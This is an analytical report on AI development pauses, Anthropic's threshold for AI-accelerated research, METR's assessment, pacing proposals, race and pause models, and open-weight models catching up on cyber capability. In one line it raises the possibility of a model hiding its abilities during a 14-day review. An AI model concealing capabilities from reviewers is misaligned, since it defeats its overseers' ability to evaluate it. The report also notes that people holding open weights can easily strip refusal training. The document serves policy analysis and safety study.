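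Computing power builds up during a pause only in the sense that chip deliveries continue. Computing time on idle chips is lost. Suppose a run has 100 days left, the developer pauses it for 14 days, and its stock of chips doubles every year. If the run gets a proportional share of the new chips, it has 2.7% more chips after the pause, and the rest of the training takes 97.4 days. The developer gets back only 2.6 of the 14 days.

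Ideas that accumulate during a pause may help developers make up more of the lost time afterwards. Researchers can still study old results, write code and run small experiments, and OpenAI's automated research continued in August. However, some ideas need large training runs to test them, so pausing the largest runs should slow this progress too. The next generation of models may make up all the lost time if its start depends on a new data centre, because pausing the current run does not delay construction.

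Even complete catch-up would have made little difference in OpenAI's case. The two-week pause and the eleven-day halt total 25 days, so with a doubling time of four months, the jump afterwards would be about 15%, too small to distinguish from ordinary differences between successive models. A long pause is much riskier. After six months, complete catch-up would mean a 2.83-fold jump, and safety researchers would have had no intermediate models on which to test their methods. A developer could reduce this risk by resuming with smaller runs and testing after each one, as OpenAI did in August before it restarted the largest run.

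The effect on competitors is easier to see. In August, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic did postpone a pretraining run in November. In the week of Astra's launch, Anthropic, Google and Meta announced updates to their leading models. OpenAI thinks frontier cyber capability is unlikely to stay with a few leading American companies for long.

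If one developer stops completely for 25 days while competitors continue at full speed, a rival that was six months behind will be about five months behind afterwards. OpenAI lost less than this because much of its work continued. On OpenAI's launch page, Astra scored 61.2 on a broad index of model ability, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. Astra was well ahead of that model on ExploitGym, a cyber test, at 42.4% to 30.4%. OpenAI therefore kept its lead on this test despite the delay, though nobody knows how large the lead would have been without it.

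This suggests that one company could pause briefly without losing much, particularly if it uses the time to fix known problems. The case for a long pause by one company is weaker, because the longer the pause lasts, the more likely a less careful rival is to release a similar model.

A joint slowdown would avoid most of this problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed Amodei's call in September to slow development so that safeguards could catch up. TechSpot reports that this has already helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit, as competitors are generally not allowed to agree to hold back their products. Governments could achieve something similar without such an agreement by adopting OpenAI's September proposal on safety documentation for frontier RL runs. Each company's pause would then last until it could show that its training was safe, and a rival that skipped this work would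 gain no head start in any country that enforced the rule.

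## Anthropic's November 2026 threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Crossing a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research makes the next model arrive sooner, which crossing a biology or cybersecurity threshold does not do by itself. The same lag therefore produces more overshoot.

If capability doubles every four months, it rises 2.83-fold during a six-month lag. If AI then makes research twice as fast, capability doubles every two months, and the same lag produces an eightfold rise, because doubling the speed squares the growth factor.

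AI might also shorten the lag by speeding up safety work. If a company could test its models and build safeguards twice as fast, the two effects would cancel out. But some of this work is hard to speed up. Anthropic's laboratory trial on biological weapons depended on people doing experiments, and a board needs time to understand a decision before approving it.

### What counts as crossing

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out two ways to meet this threshold under Anthropic's policy. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would at the baseline rate. The baseline is the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the company also compares the new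 pace with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and a continuing trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, effective compute grows ninefold a year because computation and algorithms each contribute a factor of three. At twice that pace, it would grow 81-fold a year. If computation still grew threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years' worth of improvement in one year.

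Cotra (2026) makes a similar calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, Cotra estimates that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so AI must be multiplying researchers' work by a factor of four to nine. The easiest ideas also run out sooner when research is fast, so Cotra puts the current factor at perhaps ten. Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

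Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes treating a tripling of software progress as the dangerous level and a doubling as the warning sign. Anthropic's threshold measures overall progress, which includes gains from more chips. If Cotra is right, software progress may have nearly tripled by the time overall progress has doubled, so Anthropic's threshold could be met close to the level Forethought considers dangerous.

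### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR worked. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

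METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave speed-ups between 1.1 and 2.9.

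When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The range is much wider when expressed as overshoot. The next table shows how far capability would rise during a six-month lag at each speed, assuming it previously doubled every four months.

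| Speed compared with before | Basis | Rise in six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | No speed-up | 2.83 times |
| 1.1 | METR's lowest alternative estimate | 3.14 times |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers | 4.29 times |
| 1.9 | METR's main estimate | 7.21 times |
| 2.9 | METR's highest alternative estimate | 20.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Readers can't check most of the reasons for this estimate because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

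Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Much of METR's evidence also concerned tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up may be smaller for messier work.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a less alarming explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of RL. Anthropic's progress did not speed up similarly until late 2025. Anthropic may have received the same one-time boost a year later. If so, its progress should now continue at a steady, faster rate instead of accelerating further.

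This fits both METR's view that factors other than AI assistance probably influenced the initial speed-up and the lower estimate for the industry as a whole. But METR thinks AI now explains most of why progress is still fast. I lean towards METR's explanation because it had seen internal evidence that nostalgebraist had not, but I don't have much confidence, since the evidence that could settle the matter is mostly secret.

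### When did Anthropic cross the threshold?

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it wrote that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

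METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. Cotra concluded in early November that Anthropic had crossed it by then.

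Anthropic's position changed quickly as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In its first filing, on 26 October, it warned investors that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred. *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, said Anthropic had met the threshold. Zinner quotes the company as basing this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

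A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not seem to have met the threshold. This is compatible with the later statement, which concerns the expected pace of research rather than a single model.

Expected progress is a sensible trigger for this threshold. Test scores reflect research a company has already done, and it takes several models to show a new trend. A company that waited for proof would therefore spend months developing models at the faster pace before responding. Acting on a forecast provides a safety buffer, as Anthropic's precautionary decision on biology did in 2025.

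It isn't clear whether the buffer worked. If Anthropic crossed the threshold on 15 July, it took 118 days to say so. At a doubling time of two months, capability would have risen 3.8-fold in that time. If the pace had not yet doubled by 10 November, Anthropic gave its warning early. Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it also kept METR from publishing its forecasts.

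The finding did not require Anthropic to stop. Under its policy, the company plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans to do security research and systematically test its models' alignment, with progress reports that outsiders can review.

### What could slow the loop

AI that speeds up AI research creates a feedback loop, because better models help researchers build even better ones. The loop accelerates if each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before.

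Suppose the first doubling takes four months. If every later doubling takes the same time, capability rises eightfold in a year. If each takes 80% as long as the one before, it rises about 17-fold. In theory, an unlimited number of doublings would then fit into 20 months, because 4 + 3.2 + 2.56 and so on adds up to 20. In practice, something would slow the process well before that. If each doubling takes longer than the last, the loop is already weakening, although AI is still helping.

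Experiments are one likely brake. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that physicists who thought twice as fast would not have built the first atomic bomb in half the time. AI researchers similarly have to wait for chips to run their tests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

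*labour*^0.55 × *research computing*^0.45.

If AI increases labour tenfold but the company gets no more chips for research, software progress becomes only 3.5 times as fast. Doubling that speed would require another 3.5-fold increase in labour. New ideas also become harder to find, because researchers tend to find the easy ones first.

A company can relieve the shortage by assigning more chips to research. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to do this as its researchers became more productive, and that counting the extra chips reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument concerns the computing that researchers use to test ideas. If Tadepalli is right, governments could slow the loop by limiting research computing, which is easier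 to measure than ideas.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks. Cotra discusses the same bottlenecks and still thinks a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling will keep getting shorter, and a single year of faster progress can't establish that.

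### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI published evidence of a different kind of acceleration in November. It released the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. It had measured the loss of each model on the same set of its own code, which it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the results for METR.

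OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means a model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, log-perplexity would fall as much in nine months as it would in 5.3 years at the old rate.

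This is surprising because the usual formula predicts that improvements will shrink. With the illustrative exponent of −0.1 used earlier, each tenfold increase in computation removes 21% of the remaining removable loss, so if computation grows at a steady rate, each year's reduction should be smaller than the last. OpenAI must have increased computation much faster, found better methods, or both.

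AI may have helped find those methods, but there is also a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once to a large stock of chips. According to gw, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms.

The next few models should help distinguish the two explanations, because a backlog of improvements runs out. If loss keeps falling as quickly through 2027, gw's explanation will be much less convincing. For now, the steeper trend is based on only the few models OpenAI has trained since February.

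Broader measures of capability don't show the same break in trend. METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Finished models work through problems by writing, and some may gain more than others from writing more, which pretraining loss does not measure. METR calls the explanation a hypothesis and reviewed it less thoroughly than its usual research. Until someone tests it, a sevenfold acceleration in loss should not be taken to mean that capability accelerated by the same amount.

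### What Anthropic delayed and what continued

On 30 November, 20 days after Anthropic reported meeting its research threshold, Amodei announced that the company would start pretraining its next frontier model in January instead of November. Prokerala's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that he promised to extend the delay if the company's safety and security were not good enough by then.

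Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models because they had not met its standards for more capable systems. It also limited internal use of one model while testing continued. But existing products stayed on sale, and smaller research projects went ahead. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) confirms that the delay covers pretraining of the next frontier model, not all research and development.

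Rojas reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, RL and inference to safety work such as alignment. This may slow capability research more than the delay alone would, especially if those employees had been directing large numbers of AI agents.

Holding back a model's release is a weak response to this threshold, because the users who matter most are Anthropic's own researchers. They can use an unreleased model to write code, run experiments and design its successor. A hold prevents customers from misusing the model, but it can also free chips for internal research. If the model makes researchers much more productive, Anthropic could cross further thresholds without releasing a new model.

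Anthropic already uses AI heavily for this work. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, but the increase shows how much work the company has handed over to AI. Mowshowitz quotes a rough estimate by Peter Wildeford that AI companies use their models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as members of the public do. This difference helps explain why a model could speed up research inside a company long before its release affects anyone else.

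Outsiders may also miss the acceleration if they see only released models. According to Mowshowitz, an earlier Anthropic system card put the speed-up at about 1.7, and the estimate rose to 1.9 with the latest internal models. A long hold on releases would widen the gap between public and internal models and make public tests less useful for detecting that the threshold had been crossed.

### Speed limits and limits on loss

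Limits on internal research address this problem more directly. Amodei proposes laws that include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their successors without people. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds unless safety and security have improved enough.

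Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). That is much longer than the 24-hour review it held before giving staff wide access to Mythos Preview.

A fixed 14-day wait slows progress more when new generations of models arrive faster. Suppose each generation depends entirely on help from the previous one. If a new generation takes four months, adding the wait slows progress by about 10%, and if it takes one month, by about 32%. The wait would also limit progress to 26 generations a year, however good the models became at research. But if researchers can use the previous model during the wait, as seems likely, the effect is smaller.

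The wait is also useful only if staff can find a serious problem within 14 days and are willing to act on it. Two weeks may be far too short if the model hides its abilities.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different way to slow AI development when he published the loss data. As *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it, companies would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

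A limit on loss has two practical advantages over a limit on training computation. A company that finds a better algorithm reaches the loss limit with fewer chips, so it can't use the improvement to get around the rule. Developers can also forecast loss before a large run, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, so they could tell in advance whether the run would cross the limit instead of waiting for a test result and then stopping.

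Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected that the companies' scales are not comparable. OpenAI measured its loss on its own code. Anthropic's models could get a different result on that code merely because they had seen less text like it in training. A common limit would need a shared test set, kept secret so that companies could not train on it.

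Kaplan's other main objection is that a limit on pretraining could push companies to put more effort into RL. Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model later learns through RL, so a company could keep its base model just within the limit and still use RL to make it much better at AI research. Since RL has become a major source of improvement, this could defeat the purpose of the limit unless the other measurements also covered finished models.

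The proposals work best together. A waiting period slows the use of finished models in research but allows each new model to be much stronger than the last. A loss limit restricts how strong a base model can become, but not how intensively researchers use it. A limit on research computing would slow both the development of stronger models and their use in research, though companies would have to show inspectors how they use their chips.

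Competition makes it harder for any one company to adopt these limits alone. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the October filing to mean that pacing must apply to the whole industry, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not automate its research. Anthropic did act alone a month later, but only for six weeks, and much of its research continued.

### A model of companies racing

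*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to estimate how much a common rule would slow three competing companies. In the model, the race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three stand to gain, so each has some reason to be careful but bears only part of the risk it creates.

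In Gan's main example, racing companies finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves their joint interests, they take 69 months and the probability falls to 4.1%.

Only the results for the common rule are findings from the model. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that the companies choose to race at that speed. The model also assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that companies spend half of it on capability research throughout the race.

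The formula for the length of the race shows how demanding that rule would be. If *x* is the share of computing power that goes to capability research and *T* is the time in months, then

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/*x*).

With *x* at 50%, *T* is 18 months. Halving the research share to 25% extends the race only to 22.1 months, because the companies keep adding chips and each improvement still speeds up later research. To reach 69 months, they would have to cut the share to about 0.06%. That would nearly halt research at first, but computing power grows so much in the model that by the end they would be using 3.5 times as much for research as racing companies use at the start.

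One company following the rule alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly. This supports Anthropic's case for industry-wide limits, although Gan's estimate of their benefit depends heavily on the assumed danger. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, the model can't reproduce the assumed race, however strong the competition. Gan also leaves out the benefits customers would get from better AI, so the 69-month pace is not necessarily best for society.

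In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan finds that the accord would not slow the race, because each company would still gain just as much from going faster.

### A model of countries pausing

A rule for American companies would not end competition between countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement to pause AI development between a leading country and one six months behind. Each country has to be able to detect a secret advance by the other and respond before the advance becomes decisive.

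At first, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. This is longer than its six-month lag because the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, and that help fades as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and after 24 months the follower would need only 5.74 months to catch up.

Faster cheating requires closer monitoring, which costs more. In Gan's main example, monitoring stops being worthwhile for both countries 18.9 months into the pause, when the time the follower would need to catch up falls below 6.89 months.

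| Conditions in Gan's model | How long the agreement remains supportable |
| --- | --- |
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

These figures depend on assumed costs and benefits for each country, and on the assumption that the leader always has 12 months to respond to cheating. They are mainly useful for showing how growth in computing power can undermine a pause even if nobody cheats. The AI Futures Project has proposed a US–Chinese pause from 2035 to 2040, about twice as long as the longest period in the table. A pause that long would need much cheaper monitoring, more time to respond, or an accompanying limit on new chips, since the growing stock of chips shortens the response time in the model.

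## From Claude Mythos to Kimi K3.1 Pro: how cyber capability reached open weights

A developer that holds back a dangerous model gains time only until others build something similar. In April 2026, Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. By November, anyone could download a model that performed about as well as Mythos Preview's successor in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models.

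| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 7 April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to selected partners |
| 30 April | AISI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is close behind |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5, a slightly stronger model |
| 16 June | The Chinese company Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2 |
| By about early September | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 |
| 23 October | Moonshot AI, in Beijing, offers Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own services |
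| November | Moonshot publishes the weights of K3.1 Pro |
| 8 December | AISI reports that K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Mythos 5 |

### The restricted release

Anthropic shared Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, and offered partners up to $100 million in usage credits. It wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

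An attacker needs to find a flaw and develop an exploit for it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) considers these skills separately. To measure exploit development, Epoch combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws is weaker. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered it as good as elite security researchers. But in curl, one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, the model found a single minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had already examined curl, and its lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos Preview was better than those tools at finding problems. The restriction therefore mainly withheld the ability to turn flaws into working attacks.

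### When OpenAI caught up

GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it, had succeeded in three of ten. AISI published the comparison 23 days after Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, and Axios concluded that defenders were losing their head start faster than expected.

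Ten attempts are too few to tell the two models apart. A model with a 30% success rate would succeed two or fewer times in ten attempts 38% of the time. AISI had also tested an early version of Mythos Preview. In May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a later version completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, and a second attack, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. Shah presents this as a new gain in ability, but Epoch AI identifies the later version as the one Anthropic's partners had been using since 7 April.

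Even the six-to-two split could be luck, since two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 17% of the time. But Epoch's index also suggests that Mythos Preview was better, because GPT-5.5 was only about three months ahead of the trend. OpenAI probably had a model close to Mythos Preview within a month and one as good somewhat later. It had one as good by early August at the latest, when Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview four months earlier because of this kind of ability.

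### How the tests work

AISI uses two kinds of test. Its narrow tasks each check one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out how a program functions without seeing its source code. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares models on 70 of these tasks. A technically educated person with little security experience could usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight call for more than ten years' experience. Each model gets five attempts at each task.

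The second kind is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to attack from start to finish without human help. The best-known range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. AISI measures the average number of steps a model completes over ten runs.

AISI estimates the catch-up lag by finding the closed model whose results most closely match those of a new open-weight model and counting the months between their release dates.

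The ranges in the July comparison were easier to attack than a well-defended company, because no defenders responded to the attack and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so a determined attacker might do somewhat better with them. When a model gets stuck on a range, it is also hard to tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or is bad at long tasks.

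Release dates also distort estimates of how far behind a rival is, because they leave out the time a company uses a model internally before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had wide access to an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the partners did. A rival that matches a model five months after its release may be six or seven months behind.

### Four to seven months behind

AISI estimated in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capability. For models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

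| Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Test | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI's narrow tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI's ranges | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI's narrow tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 | The closed frontier of the time | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
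| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Three new AISI ranges | About 5 months |

AISI's range applies to the best open-weight model at the time. DeepSeek V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the frontier on The Last Ones, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier.

In a separate test, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026), which supports the four-month figure.

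Epoch's estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the result in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October. It doesn't show that the lag had grown since July, because Epoch used a different mix of tests, mostly of exploit development. GLM-5.2 was also nearly seven months behind on AISI's cyber ranges, so open-weight models may catch up faster on isolated skills than on complete attacks.

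It is unclear whether cyber capability spreads more slowly than general ability. In May, Epoch AI put the average lag in general ability since January at four months, shorter than its later estimate for cyber. For GLM-5.2, CAISI found a longer lag in general ability than in cyber, with the model's overall ability resembling that of a model from December 2025, six months earlier. A lag of four to seven months is about as precise an estimate as the evidence allows.

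### Kimi K3.1 Pro reaches the level of Mythos 5

In the summer of 2026 Moonshot's best model, Kimi K3, was still far behind the strongest models. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, published a joint British and American test of it. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

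K3.1 Pro came about three months later. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. Moonshot did not need a new base model, so a limit on pretraining would not have prevented the improvement.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences. K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range, but two closed models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had already beaten it, according to Kovacs's *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026). AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has broadly held, while the capability available to everyone has risen.

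Mythos 5 is only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so open-weight models had probably reached Mythos Preview's level by November, seven months after Anthropic restricted it. Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks GLM-5.3 had already crossed that level, which would make the delay about five months (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026).

The actual delay of five to seven months is shorter than the earlier trend suggested. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend and open-weight developers had stayed four to seven months behind that trend, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to catch up with Mythos Preview. The uncertainty in Epoch's estimate widens this range to between seven and 20 months, which still puts the actual delay at or below the bottom. Open-weight developers seem to have also made an unusually large jump.

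Moonshot says it tried to limit the danger. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the company reduced the model's offensive capabilities. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it did so partly by cutting hacking data. The model might have scored higher on AISI's ranges without these changes, though they concerned writing exploits, which is only part of what a range tests. The changes did not keep K3.1 Pro below the level of Mythos 5.

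### Independent development and distillation

OpenAI came close to Mythos Preview within weeks, too soon to have copied it. Companies train their models to write software, use tools and work through long tasks because customers pay for these skills, and the same skills are useful for breaking into computers. Moonshot's results fit this explanation. It reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of realistic programming tasks, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. A model can become good at hacking even if its developer removes hacking exercises from the training data.

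Developers can catch up faster through distillation, training on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an American official who considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

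The news site The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was weak at hacking. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced offensive requests, so a rival that collected Claude's answers would get few examples of serious hacking. Its model could then match Claude on ordinary tests without learning to develop exploits. AISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for its tests, so it measured abilities that outside customers could hardly reach.

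This is plausible, but nobody outside Moonshot knows what its training data contained. Even if the explanation is right, the protection was brief, because K3.1 Pro made up much of the difference within about three months. Filters on a model's hacking answers can slow a rival that relies on copying, but they do little to stop one that teaches its model general programming skills and then improves it through its own reinforcement learning.

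### Falling costs

Open-weight models are often cheaper to use than the closed models they catch up with. AISI calculated that a full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek $0.28.

Low prices make repeated attempts affordable. For $1,000, an attacker could pay for 11 runs with Opus or 840 with DeepSeek. If each run independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 10% with 11 runs and more than 99.9% with 840. This advantage disappears if the cheaper model always gets stuck at the same step, as a weaker model may well do on a long attack.

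Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an attack that costs $1,000 today would cost about $280 in six months. The estimate covers AI benchmarks in general, so it may not hold for hacking.

Running the largest models privately is still difficult. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Even with each parameter compressed to half a byte, the weights alone would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that misuse of the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced attackers. But attackers with less money can rent access from a hosting company instead of buying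 the hardware.

### Why developers can't undo an open release

By publishing a model's weights, a developer permanently gives up the power to ban users, improve filters or withdraw the model. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI says people with the weights can often reverse such training easily. One person who removes the safeguards can share the altered copy with everyone else.

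In a joint framework from the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai itself, Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that open-weight developers set lower triggers than closed-model developers. They also point out that developers can no longer see how people use a model once it is published, which makes misuse harder to notice or trace. A security update helps only the users who choose to install it.

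Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own services for about 12 days before the date by which it had promised to release the weights. During this time it could still have tightened the safeguards or kept the weights private. Maier noted that outsiders could not yet verify the company's claims. AISI published its results about five weeks after the promised date, too late to affect the decision to release the weights.

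A developer could avoid this by giving outside testers access first and publishing the weights only after seeing their results. If testing takes six weeks, a six-week delay is minor compared with a mistake that nobody can reverse. But one developer's caution would achieve little if another had already published a similar model. OpenAI could make the same argument for gpt-oss in biology.

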